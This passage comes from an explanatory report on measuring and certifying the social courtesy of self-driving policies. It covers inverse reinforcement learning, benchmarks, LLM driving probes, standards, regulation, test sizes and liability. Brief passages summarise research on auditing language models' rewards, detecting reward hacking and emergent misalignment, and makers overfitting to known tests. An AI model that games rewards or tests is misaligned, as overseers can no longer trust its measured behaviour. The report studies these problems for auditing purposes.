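1. Assume a form for the payoffs. Schwarting and colleagues built theirs from factors such as delay, comfort and distance to other cars, and learned the weights from recordings of US Highway 101.
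2. For each candidate angle, calculate the path that a driver with that angle would take, given that the other driver is also responding as well as possible.
3. Compare each path with what the driver actually did. The closer the match, the more likely the angle.
4. Repeat as the scene unfolds.

In the earlier merge, going first gives the ramp car a reward of 10 and the other car 4, while yielding gives them 7 and 9. Suppose that the ramp car's angle is either 0 or 45 degrees, with equal probability. A common assumption is that a driver chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^U, so better actions are more likely but not certain. A 0-degree driver then yields 5% of the time and a 45-degree driver 80% of the time. If the car yields, Bayes' rule raises the probability of 45 degrees from 50% to 94%.

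Schwarting and colleagues tested their method on 92 real merges, against a baseline that treated other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes. Modelling every driver as selfish reduced the prediction error by 5%, using the best fixed social-orientation angle for each merge reduced it by 18%, and re-estimating the angle throughout reduced it by 25%. In one merge, the driver in the lane looked selfish while leaving no gap, prosocial a few seconds later when dropping back, and selfish again after closing up. Because the angle can change this quickly, it describes how a driver is behaving at the time rather than a stable trait.

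Better predictions show that the angle is useful, but not that it is correct. Schwarting and colleagues also ran a stricter test on a simulated car whose true angle was 80 degrees. The estimate was imprecise at first, converged on the true value once the car was competing with another for the same space, and drifted away after the merge. A policy's behaviour on a quiet road therefore reveals almost nothing about its social orientation.

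*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) uses a Bayesian version of IRL. It keeps a probability for every possible angle and updates these probabilities with each new stretch of motion, so their spread shows how uncertain the estimate is. On American highway data, the system's average prediction error was 0.28 metres, compared with 0.35 for the best competing method.

An example from Zhou and colleagues shows how such an estimate can go wrong. A car travelling at about 16 metres per second wants to merge into a lane where another car is doing about 7. The slower car's estimated angle quickly rises from about 0 to about 135 degrees, which they interpret as strong altruism because the car leaves room. But at 135 degrees the formula gives a driver's own payoff a weight of −0.71, so this driver would be trying to make itself worse off. The car was slow from the start and may just have been in slow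 traffic.

The assumed payoffs can determine the result in advance. In *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) calculate the angle from how far each car moves forward. A driver travelling at 10 metres per second beside a car travelling at 20 gets an angle of 63 degrees, which is in the altruistic band, whatever the reason for driving slowly. They also limit the angle to between 0 and 90 degrees, so no driver can be classed as competitive.

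### From human drivers to trained policies

These three papers estimate the angles of human drivers. A trained policy should be easier to study, because a tester can run it through the same scene many times and may be able to read its action probabilities directly. Yang and colleagues calculated angles for the trained policies in their crossing game, but they did not search for the weights that best explained the policies' choices.

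*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) was an early attempt to use IRL to recover the rewards behind language models trained on human feedback. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew which reward IRL should recover. They then compared the model's responses with the original model's and inferred which reward would favour the new ones. They kept a range of possible rewards, which narrowed as evidence accumulated. To check the result, they trained the original model on the inferred reward, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true one.

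It is unclear whether anyone has done the same for the social orientation of an end-to-end driving policy. The policies that Poots trained at known angles would make a good first test. If a method can't recover those angles, there is no reason to trust its estimate for a policy whose angle is unknown.

### Courtesy or self-protection?

Even a complete record of a policy's behaviour may not reveal its reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour "inherently ill-posed", because several rewards can lead to the same best policy.

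The payoffs in the merge have so far left out the risk of a crash. Let c be the ramp car's expected loss from a collision if it goes first, which is the probability of a crash times the loss to that car if one happens. Going first is then worth 10 − c to the ramp car and yielding is worth 7, so a purely selfish car yields whenever c is above 3. A 4% chance of a crash with a loss of 100 would be enough, since c would be 4. The car would look courteous to an onlooker, although the other driver's interests played no part in the decision.

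More generally, the car yields when tan(θ) is above (3 − c) / 5, which gives a different threshold for each level of risk:

| Expected collision cost (c) | Angle above which the car yields |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31° |
| 1 | 22° |
| 2 | 11° |
| 3 | 0° |
| 4 | −11° |

An observer who doesn't know c therefore learns little from seeing the car yield. In the example with two candidate angles, seeing the car yield once raised the probability of 45 degrees to 94%. If c is 4, even the selfish driver yields 73% of the time, and the same observation raises it only to 57%.

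Watching more merges of the same kind doesn't show whether the car yields to protect itself or to spare others, because in ordinary traffic a smaller gap is both riskier for the merging car and worse for the driver behind it. A tester can separate the two explanations by varying the harm to others while holding the car's own risk fixed. In a simulator, the tester can keep the gap and the nearest car the same and add more cars further back that would also have to brake. A purely selfish policy would yield equally often however many cars were added. This test differs from FairYield's paired tests, which changed who the pedestrian was.

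With two such tests, the tester can estimate both unknowns. Let b be what the ramp car gains by going first, before counting the risk (3 in the example), and H the total harm to the other drivers (5 in the example). The car yields when H × tan(θ) is above b − c. Suppose that the tester increases H and finds that the policy starts yielding at H = 5. The tester then makes the wait for the next gap longer, so that b is 5, and the policy now holds out until H = 10. This gives two equations:

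5 × tan(θ) = 3 − c

10 × tan(θ) = 5 − c

Subtracting one from the other gives tan(θ) = 0.4, so the angle is about 22 degrees and c is 1.

The exact angle depends on the tester's assumed payoffs, including the assumption that harm to several drivers adds up. The basic comparison depends less on these assumptions. If changing H doesn't change how often the policy yields, consideration for those drivers can't explain its yielding. If it does, the tester still has to rule out other causes, such as a habit of hanging back in dense traffic copied from the policy's demonstrators.

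### Asking language models what they would do

A tester can also ask a language model how it would drive. Bao, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, described four everyday situations to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, in English, Chinese and French. Each situation came with an assertive, a middle and a cautious option. At a freeway merge, for example, the options were to force its way in, to signal and see whether the other driver yields, or to slow down and merge behind.

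They drew 1,500 variants of each situation, changing details such as the weather, the size of the gap and how urgently the passenger needed to arrive. For the three situations below, they divided the variants among the nine combinations of model and language, about 167 each.

| Situation | Assertive | Middle | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging onto a freeway | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| Letting another vehicle merge | 14% | 23% | 63% |
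| Driving behind a cyclist | 11% | 14% | 75% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model. At the merge, its probability of choosing to wait was more than 50 percentage points higher than DeepSeek's or Llama's, after adjusting for the other factors. Those two models were more assertive, especially towards other vehicles.

The prompt's language also mattered. At the merge, the probability of the assertive option was roughly 10 to 15 percentage points higher with French and Chinese prompts than with English ones. English prompts also drew the most cautious answers when the model had to let someone else merge, although the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether French or Chinese drew the most assertive ones. Bao and colleagues translated the prompts back into English and found little change in meaning or tone, so poor translation is unlikely to be the cause. They suggest that developers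 do most of their safety training in English, or that French texts reflect a more assertive driving culture, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

A model's label did not apply in every situation. Llama was assertive towards other vehicles but always chose the cautious option behind a cyclist, so no single angle would summarise its answers well. When a pedestrian was near a crosswalk, GPT-4o and Llama always chose the middle option, slowing down but continuing to move, and DeepSeek chose it 95% of the time.

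These answers also mix courtesy with self-protection, because the cautious option is usually both kinder to others and safer for the car. Rain, which mainly changes the risk, raised the probability of waiting at the merge by about 60 points. Other variants come closer to changing only the stakes for other people. The probability of waiting rose by about 9 points when the vehicle on the freeway was an emergency vehicle, and the probability of staying behind the cyclist rose by about 8 points when the cyclist was a child. The models' choices therefore seem to depend on other people's interests, but much less than on danger. Even the 9-point rise could come from a learned rule about giving way to emergency vehicles.

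All of these are stated choices, and no car carried them out, even in simulation. In a real system, a planner would have to turn "merge forcefully" into steering and acceleration, and a safety layer might block it. Bao and colleagues point out that the car's behaviour could then reflect the safety layer more than the language model.

Giving language models the SVO questionnaire doesn't work well either. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave it to eight models and found that the scores changed with the type of prompt and the order of presentation. But a model can apparently act out an angle it is given without having a stable one of its own. The team assigned the models angles and had them play a game where two players take turns either to pass or to end the game and keep 75% of a growing pot. At almost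 every turn, models with higher angles were less likely to end the game.

The same study shows how quickly a measurement can go out of date. With no assigned angle, GPT-5.1 always passed in one version of the game. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took the money from the third turn onwards.

### Why benchmarks miss the trait

Developers already test their driving policies on benchmarks, but some of these base part of the score on how closely a policy follows the recorded drive. That part of the score rewards copying the recorded driver, whether the driver was polite or rude. If the recorded driver pushed in at a merge and the policy waits two seconds longer in traffic moving at 15 metres per second, it ends up 30 metres behind the recorded car's position and loses points for the rest of the clip. A policy that pushed in would also lose points if the recorded driver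 had waited.

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, call the points lost in this way the "imitation premium". Replaying the recorded drive always scores 100 on the closeness rules, however badly the person drove. The gap between a replay and any other policy is therefore the sum of two parts:

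gap = imitation premium + difference in driving quality

They measured both parts for their own planner, which follows a ranked list of driving rules and does not learn from recordings. In 150 simulated scenes from the Waymo dataset, it scored 10.1 points below the replay on the two closeness rules but only 0.04 points below it on sixteen rules about safety and traffic law. With all 25 rules counted, the planner lost to the replay in 44 scenes and won in 32. On the sixteen rules alone, it lost in 30 and won in 34. Despite this near-tie, the planner had some real weaknesses, mostly in the hardest scenes, such as a drop of 2.3 points on speed limits.

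Hajieghrary and colleagues use an empty road with two lanes to prove that closeness to a recorded drive can't measure driving quality. The recorded car drove in one lane. One policy copies it exactly, and another drives identically in the other lane. The two are equally safe, legal and comfortable, but the one in the other lane scores lower. A total score that includes closeness therefore can't identify how well a policy drives. Their proof is about driving quality, but the same reasoning applies to social orientation, because a high score could come from a courteous policy compared with a courteous recording or from a pushy policy compared with a pushy one.

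Removing the closeness rules makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't measure courtesy. The 25-degree and 40-degree policies make opposite choices at the merge, yet both could pass all sixteen remaining rules if neither causes a collision or breaks the law. Some of these rules cover yielding at crosswalks and following distance, so some inconsiderate driving would violate them. But the rules only test whether a policy crossed a threshold, so they don't measure how much it would give up for someone else.

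### One angle or two numbers?

Even a perfect estimate of the angle would not separate selfish drivers from reckless ones. To do that, *SocialDriveGen* adds a second number, λ, for how much weight safety and comfort get compared with the task:

reward = λ × (cos(φ) × own safety and comfort + sin(φ) × others' safety and comfort) + own task

The angle φ describes how a driver divides concern between themselves and others, and λ is the total amount of concern. A selfish driver has a high λ and a φ near 0, while a reckless driver has a low λ.

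The choice of formula can change how a policy is classified. In the two merge tests, the policy acted as if c were 1. Suppose the tester knows from the simulator that the true expected collision cost was 2.5. The policy then gave both its own safety and harm to others a weight of 0.4 relative to its own progress. The one-angle formula puts this policy at 22 degrees, just inside the individualistic band. The two-number formula gives it an angle of 45 degrees and a λ of 0.57. By this measure, the policy weighs its own safety and that of others equally, but gives both too little weight compared with its own progress. To correct this, a developer would have to raise λ, not the angle.

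*SocialDriveGen* used the two numbers to generate traffic scenes, not to measure a trained policy. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.3 raised the cars' average task score from 0.37 to 0.69, so λ clearly had an effect. The evidence that the angle had an effect is weaker. Close interactions, defined as scenes with less than four seconds to a potential collision, made up 73% of scenes at −45 degrees, 67% at 0 and 64% at 45. All the reported shares are multiples of 1/55, which suggests that there were only 55 scenes per setting. If so, the share fell by only two or three scenes from one angle to the next.

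### Looking inside the policy

Interpretability research looks for the internal features that produce a model's behaviour, so it could in principle show whether a policy represents other people's interests. *IR$^3$* (2026) combines interpretability with IRL for language models. It infers a reward from a trained model's behaviour, then searches that reward for features linked to reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. But the inferred reward is computed by a separate network, so features found there don't show that the model itself contains anything similar.

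The experiments on emergent misalignment give more direct evidence, since blocking a few directions in a model's internal activity during fine-tuning prevented the bad behaviour. That result might not apply to cloned driving policies, which may lack an internal quantity that represents the other driver's interests.

Researchers could look for such a quantity in the same matched merges by recording the policy's internal activity while changing only the harm to others. They would find a direction along which the activity changes with that harm, then suppress it. If the policy stopped responding to the additional cars but otherwise drove as before, the direction would be something close to an internal weight on other people. If no direction had that effect, the policy's courtesy might be a collection of separate habits, and an angle measured at merges would be a poor guide to how it treats a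 cyclist.

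## Why is this behaviour hard to certify?

Even an accurate measurement of an angle or a yield rate is no basis for approving or rejecting a car until somebody decides which values are acceptable. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's check that a system complies with regulations. That body usually relies on standards, written by panels of experts, that set out how a maker can prove compliance. Many regulations cover brakes and headlamps, but almost none cover how a car should behave toward other drivers at a merge.

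### From requirement to safety case

To certify that a car stops at red lights, engineers start with a requirement, for example that the car must stop before the line whenever it can do so without braking hard. In a car with separate modules, they trace this requirement to the parts that have to meet it: the software that recognises the light, the planning rule for stopping, and the brakes. They test each part and then the whole car. The results go into a safety case, which consists of a claim (the car stops at red lights), the evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. If a test fails, the engineers can use the trace to find the part that needs repair.

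For a merge, this process usually fails at the first step, because nobody has written the requirement. "The car must merge courteously" is not testable, because two testers could watch the same merge and disagree. A testable version might apply to merges where going first would make another driver brake harder than 2 m/s² and waiting would delay the car by less than three seconds. It would require the car to wait in at least 90% of those merges. An engineer could write that in an afternoon, but somebody first has to decide that it is worth writing. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss et al., 2020) calls the lack of clear, actionable requirements a significant bottleneck for verifying autonomous systems in general.

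The omission often begins earlier, when engineers list hazards. *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, lists collisions, hard braking, moving doors, electric shock, fire and assault on board. It covers a car that stops less readily for some pedestrians only if the car hits one of them. The company's engineers wrote a safety goal for each listed hazard, so they wrote none for unequal stopping that causes no collision.

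It is also hard to trace a requirement to a component, because an end-to-end policy has no separate module for merging. An engineer could instead trace the requirement to the dataset and record how many clips show a driver giving way, but could not tell from that count how the policy behaves. In the two-city example, the same change in the mix of clips barely affected one kind of policy and reversed the behaviour of another.

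Tests are easier to write when the law already defines the required behaviour. A study summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, developed 398 criteria for checking whether an automated car obeys traffic rules. There seems to be no comparable list for courtesy, and a car could meet all 398 criteria and still cut in front of other drivers whenever it is legal to do so.

The safety case doesn't reveal the omission either. An assessor checks whether the evidence supports the maker's claims, and can easily spot a missing test for a stated claim. But if the maker never claimed that the car treats pedestrians equally, the safety case can look complete without any evidence on whether it does.

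### What the standards and rules require

The table lists the main documents and shows whether an assessor could use them to test courtesy or equal treatment. The first three are voluntary standards. Their current versions appear in a reading list compiled for a UN working group on AI in vehicles (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

| Document | Could an assessor test courtesy? | Could an assessor test equal treatment? |
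|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448:2022 | Only if rudeness could injure someone | Only if the difference could injure someone |
| UL 4600 | If the maker claims it | If the maker claims it |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Only as part of a safety requirement | Partly, through checks of the training data |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | Only "unreasonable disruption" of traffic | Not explicitly |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Partly, through what careful drivers do | Possibly, if ministers write it into the safety principles |
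| EU AI Act | No | In principle, but its data rules don't apply directly to cars |

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when low sun blinds a camera or a planner misjudges a gap. A pushy policy is not malfunctioning either, since it works exactly as its developers trained it. But the standard defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, so it does not count as harm when a driver brakes for a merging car, swears and drives on.

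Under UL 4600, a developer must write a safety case and consider long lists of possible problems, but the standard sets no pass mark for driving. One developer could claim that its cars yield equally to everyone, and an assessor would then ask for evidence, but a competitor could leave that claim out of its safety case.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, including training data. Developers derive dataset requirements from the system's safety requirements, then check properties such as whether the data is representative. Representative data doesn't guarantee equal treatment and can work against it. A representative sample of driving in Austin would include drivers' tendency to yield less often to Black pedestrians. A developer who wants a policy that treats everyone alike might have to make the data less representative of how people drive.

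Two other standards on the reading list are closely related to the subject. ISO/TS 5083:2025 covers safety in automated driving, and a draft published by ISO uses a calculation of collision rates to illustrate validation. ISO 39003:2023 covers ethics in autonomous vehicles, but it guides designers on what to consider and doesn't prescribe outcomes.

### The UN regulation

The most important new approval rule is UN Regulation No. 185. A UN forum approved it on 24 June 2026, together with a related technical regulation for countries with other legal systems (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

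The maker of an automated driving system (ADS) must show that it is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, the maker must provide a safety case and an audited safety management system as evidence, and must keep monitoring the cars after approval. The related technical regulation contains clauses such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". But Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from another law firm, points out that the regulation sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements.

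The closest thing to a courtesy rule is a paragraph on unreasonable disruption to traffic. In April 2026, the UK proposed guidance on how to interpret it, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under that guidance, joining from a ramp would count as normal interaction even if other drivers have to adapt their speed, so a policy that goes first at the merge and one that yields would both pass.

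The standard set by the "competent and careful" driver could also vary between makers. Another British proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each maker explain how it determines that driver's level of safety, taking national differences into account. One maker could use a model of an ideal driver and another a list of good behaviours. A maker could therefore include courtesy in its definition, but an authority would have little basis for requiring it.

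The regulation excludes driver assistance systems, including Tesla's supervised system in Europe. A separate United Nations regulation covers assistance systems whose driver remains responsible throughout. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles and no federal safety rule for automated driving is in force, so Waymo's change to its cars' driving behaviour in San Francisco needed no approval of this kind. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, so a courtesy rule there would need something like the 90% threshold. That would make the rule harder to write, but easier to enforce than a general duty to be careful.

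The UN text is expected to go through at least two more rounds of amendments, according to a request summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, so a country could still propose a clause on equal treatment.

### The UK and the EU

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose joint report led to the Act, also discussed equity in the distribution of risk and whether a standard must be measurable. Some courtesy would be testable under the Act because official advice describes what careful drivers do. Under the Highway Code, for example, a turning driver should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross the side road. The Code gives much less guidance on how large a gap a car should leave for another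 driver at a busy merge.

The EU AI Act has the most relevant wording on data. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could affect safety or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take account of the place and setting where people will use the system, which would bear directly on a car trained in one country and sold in another. But these duties don't apply directly to cars that need EU type approval, which is the authorities' permission to sell a model. Instead, the Commission must take them into account when it writes certain vehicle rules. (An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since come into force, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), so deadlines in the original Act may be out of date.)

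The EU's approval rules for fully automated cars, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), focus on freedom from unreasonable safety risk. Even a written requirement can go untested under such rules. Commenting on a draft, ETSC welcomed the requirement that cars anticipate what other road users will do, but objected that the assessment did not explicitly cover it. It also wanted authorities to check on the road, not only in an audit, that a car follows the traffic rules of each country where it will drive.

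The UN working group on AI in vehicles is drafting a catalogue of AI risks, and unequal performance was one of the disputed entries. According to summaries by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), in June 2026 Canada proposed text describing bias as "systematic performance disparities", while two industry bodies, OICA for carmakers and CLEPA for suppliers, proposed deleting the paragraph on such disparities and keeping the one before it. They may only have wanted to avoid repetition. The group plans to submit a formal document in June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), but it will be a reference for regulators, not a binding rule.

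### How many encounters would a test need?

Suppose that a regulator did require equal treatment, and that a policy yields to one group of pedestrians 90% of the time and to another 88% of the time. Two percentage points may seem trivial, but over a million encounters with the second group, they amount to 20,000 more failures to yield. The number of encounters needed in each group to detect the gap is approximately

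n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two yield rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so a fair policy would fail the test one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. With yield rates of 0.90 and 0.88, the expression in square brackets is 0.1956 and the squared gap is 0.0004, so n is about 3,840 per group.

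The gap enters as a square, so small differences are very expensive to detect:

| Yield rates | Encounters per group |
|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 60 |
| 90% and 80% | 200 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 |
| 90% and 88% | 3,840 |
| 90% and 89% | 14,750 |

A modest test would be enough to catch a large bias. The gap between visibly homeless pedestrians and others in Austin was so wide that about 40 encounters per group would reveal a similar one. Gaps of a few points are harder to detect, and they are the most likely to remain after a developer's own checks.

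A full test also needs many comparisons. Six groups of pedestrians in four cities make 24 combinations, which need about 92,000 encounters in total. If the maker releases six software versions a year, testing them all takes about 553,000 encounters. Even that is too few, because comparing five of the groups with the sixth in each city makes 20 comparisons, and at 5% significance a perfectly fair policy would fail one of them on average. The usual correction is to divide the significance threshold by 20, which raises the requirement to about 7,300 encounters per group in each city, or 175,000 per version.

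Behaviour toward small groups is even harder to certify. Only 2.1% of the Austin encounters with complete records involved someone who looked homeless. Because there would be so many encounters with everyone else, about 2,100 with this group would be enough to reveal a two-point gap, but a fleet would have to log about 100,000 encounters in total to collect that many.

The encounters must also be comparable. A policy that can't tell who is homeless might yield to 95% of people who cross legally and 60% of those who don't. At Austin's rates of illegal crossing, it would yield to 87.6% of visibly homeless pedestrians and 92.2% of the others, a gap of 4.6 points that comes entirely from how often each group crosses illegally. A regulator might still object to that gap, but retraining the policy on pictures of differently dressed people would not close it.

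A maker with little data can pass easily. With 200 encounters per group, a test has only about a 10% chance of detecting the gap between 90% and 88%, so the maker could usually report, truthfully, that it found no significant difference. A better rule would require the maker to show that any gap is smaller than two points, so a maker with too little data would fail. If the policy really does yield to both groups 90% of the time, showing this with the same 80% chance of success takes about 3,850 encounters per group, almost the same number as detecting a two-point gap.

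Matched pairs of simulator runs, which differ only in the pedestrian's appearance, make the task much easier. If the change in appearance makes the policy stop yielding in 2.5% of scenes and start yielding in 0.5%, the gap is again two points, but about 590 pairs are enough to detect it because the rest of the scene is the same in both runs. The result applies to real roads only if the policy reacts to simulated people as it does to real ones, which the tester would have to check against road data.

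### Why each retraining reopens the question

All these figures apply to one version of the policy. Topcu and colleagues conclude that assurance is "context-dependent and not once and for all", and a learned policy's context includes the data used for its latest update. A developer may add recordings from a new city or adjust a filter to fix an unrelated fault, and either could change the yield rate.

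Traditional certification requires retesting only the parts that a change affects, so a maker who changes the headlamps doesn't need to retest the brakes. But retraining an end-to-end network can alter all of its behaviour, so the maker can't rule out a change in yielding even if the new clips were about parking. Draft UN guidance from 2023, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommended that AI software updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. However, a maker who has never measured yielding can't know whether an update changed it significantly.

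The maker can check the new version with less work than starting again by running it and the old version on the same stored encounters and counting how often their decisions differ. If they differ in 50 of 10,000 encounters with some group, the yield rate for that group in those encounters can't have moved by more than half a percentage point. This bound holds without any explanation of either network. But it doesn't cover situations missing from the stored set, and recorded pedestrians can't react to the new version. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from an intergovernmental transport think tank, also warns that makers can overfit to known test scenarios, and recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising them.

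Monitoring after approval is meant to catch what tests miss, but it also depends on what counts as an event. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs*, a British proposal, would have the maker investigate risk events and infractions. A car that drives past someone waiting at the kerb without forcing anyone to jump back may count as neither. A two-point gap would consist of thousands of such cases, so monitoring would detect it only if ordinary encounters were also counted.

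### A safer car can be a ruder one

A lower crash rate is no evidence about a fleet's social orientation, and it can even go together with pushier driving. Many people would still say that crash rates matter far more than social behaviour. If a fleet injures half as many people as human drivers do, delaying it for two months to study its social behaviour could lead to more deaths.

At the earlier merge, cutting the car's expected loss from a collision from 2 to 1 raised the angle above which it yields from 11 to 22 degrees. Suppose that better sensors and faster braking have the same effect for a policy at 15 degrees. It used to yield at this merge and now goes first. It gives others the same weight as before, but its expected loss from a collision is smaller. The collision count may fall while the drivers behind brake more often.

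A worse problem is that an automated fleet can be safer than human drivers on average but more dangerous for some pedestrians. Suppose that human drivers injure 10 pedestrians per million crossings in every group, while an automated fleet injures 4 per million in a majority that makes up 90% of crossings and 12 per million in the remaining 10%. The fleet's overall rate is 4.8, less than half the human rate, yet people in the minority are 20% more likely to be injured than they were with human drivers. ITF recommends supplementing simple comparisons between automated and human driving with an analysis of how the risk is distributed among the population.

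Counting injuries would take far too long to expose this. With the same significance and power as before, distinguishing 12 injuries per million crossings from 10 takes about 43 million crossings by the minority group with each kind of driver. A regulator who counted failures to yield would find a problem far sooner, because they are much more common than injuries, as long as failing to yield does lead to injuries.

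### Safety in numbers or safety by design?

This disagreement comes from two views of how anyone can know that a self-driving car is safe. One, safety in numbers, is that the car's record shows whether it is safe, for example through miles driven or crashes avoided. The other, safety by design, is that the car should be considered dangerous until its developers can explain how it works, how it might fail and what would happen if it did.

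The case for certifying learned policies on measured results is strong. Regulators approve vaccines on trial results, even where scientists don't fully understand the mechanism, and examiners pass learner drivers by watching them drive. Nobody can explain every decision of a large conventional program either. Human drivers also get their licences without anyone testing whether they stop equally for everyone, and drivers in Austin did not stop equally. Rejecting an automated car for a bias smaller than that of human drivers could leave pedestrians worse off.

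Part of this argument holds for social behaviour too. A tester who runs 590 matched pairs of scenes can learn whether the policy treats two groups differently without understanding the network. But the numbers that companies usually collect don't measure this. The US has roughly 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, and a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. It could drive all of those miles without anyone recording how often it yields.

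The comparison with human drivers is also limited because their habits vary, while all cars running the same policy share the same habits. A pedestrian whom one human driver ignores may have better luck with the next, but a pedestrian who meets the fleet every day could be at a disadvantage every time.

An engineer who starts from the design would ask who graded the clips, what the reward leaves out and which cities supplied the data. The answers could point to a likely problem before the car is ever driven. For example, the five-star standard for Tesla's clips suggests a bias towards the passenger. But the answers can't show how large the effect is, because nobody can calculate a trained network's yield rate from its design documents. Reviewers who start from a conventional hazard list may also never consider unequal treatment.

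Design evidence is most useful for explaining a result and predicting whether it will hold elsewhere. Fisher and colleagues argue that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted as it did. They distinguish a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit from one that speeds to avoid an accident. Each possible cause of the Tesla's speeding in Brussels would need a different repair and lead to different behaviour in the next city.

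Regulators should therefore judge this trait first by outcome evidence, provided that somebody has defined the outcome, and use design evidence to decide how far to trust the result beyond the tested version and streets. To get both, they would need access to the training data as well as the cars. ITF recommends that public authorities or vetted third parties be able to check how developers acquire and process data. But approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how developers build AI systems, according to the proposal that set up the UN working group, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*. ITF adds that the people with the necessary skills are concentrated in the private sector.

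## Who is liable for behaviour that nobody chose?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the name "responsibility gap" to a worry about machines that learn. If nobody can predict what such a machine will do, it seems unfair to hold anyone responsible for the harm it does. For a car that has learned to be pushy, the argument runs like this:

1. People answer for a harm only if they intended it or could have foreseen it.
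2. Nobody intended the car to be pushy.
3. Nobody could have foreseen that it would be.
4. So nobody answers for the harm.

People can owe compensation for harm they neither intended nor foresaw, though they may not be morally to blame for it. *When Engineering Meets Economics*, a review of the law and economics of automated driving by Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, describes the two basic regimes of tort law, which governs compensation for harm. Under strict liability, a party pays for any damage it causes. For example, someone who keeps a tiger must compensate anyone it bites, however good the fence was. Under fault-based liability, or negligence, a party pays only if it also failed to take due care.

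A data artefact is, by definition, a trait that nobody intended. But some pushy behaviour was deliberate, such as Tesla's rolling stop and the general assertiveness of Waymo's cars.

Whether anyone could have foreseen the trait depends on how precise the foresight has to be. In a British case from 1963, *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned in the explosion that followed. The House of Lords held that it was enough that burns from an unguarded lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, it is enough for a carmaker to foresee that a policy may copy the manners in its training data, even if it could not foresee that its car would cut in on a particular cyclist. Researchers have now published several forms of this copying. A completely new kind of trait could still be unforeseeable, as emergent misalignment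 probably was before its discovery.

Stilgoe warns in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* that deep learning could become "codified irresponsibility", a convenient way for companies to avoid both liability and learning. On this view, someone is answerable in principle, but it is impossible to show who or for what.

### A cyclist and a small gap

Suppose a company trains a driverless taxi mainly on recordings of assertive drivers. The taxi pulls across a bicycle lane about a second ahead of a cyclist, who brakes, falls and breaks her collarbone. The taxi never touches her. Its policy takes gaps this small 30% of the time, as often as the drivers it copied. The company could have trained the policy on a broader mix of drivers, and it would then have taken such gaps only 12% of the time.

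To win a negligence claim, the cyclist has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused her injury. Carmakers plainly owe a duty to people on the road, so most of the argument would be about breach. American courts often use a formula that the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability P of the harm times the size L of the loss:

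B < P × L

In an invented example, the company's taxis meet 10 million such gaps a year, and the patient version would take 1.8 million fewer of them. If each wait lasts four seconds, passengers lose 2,000 hours, worth $50,000 at $25 an hour. Retraining and testing cost another $300,000, so B is $350,000. If one cut-in in 200,000 injures a cyclist, the patient version prevents nine injuries a year. At $60,000 per injury, P × L is $540,000, which is more than B, so the company was careless not to use the patient version.

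The formula gives the cyclist's injury and the passenger's time the same weight, which is a social value orientation of 45 degrees. A company that weighed cyclists' injuries as a 25-degree policy does, at an exchange rate of 0.47, would value the nine injuries at about $252,000 and keep the assertive version. At 40 degrees it would value them at about $453,000 and switch. So negligence law already contains a standard for social value orientation, at least where somebody gets hurt.

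The company's best reply is that its car drove like an average person. Hand rejected a similar defence in 1932 in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugboats that went to sea without working radios. Few tugs carried radios then, but Hand held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. Average driving is also a poor standard of care because the average includes careless drivers. Still, jurors who take such gaps themselves may find the reply persuasive.

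### Design defects in the United States

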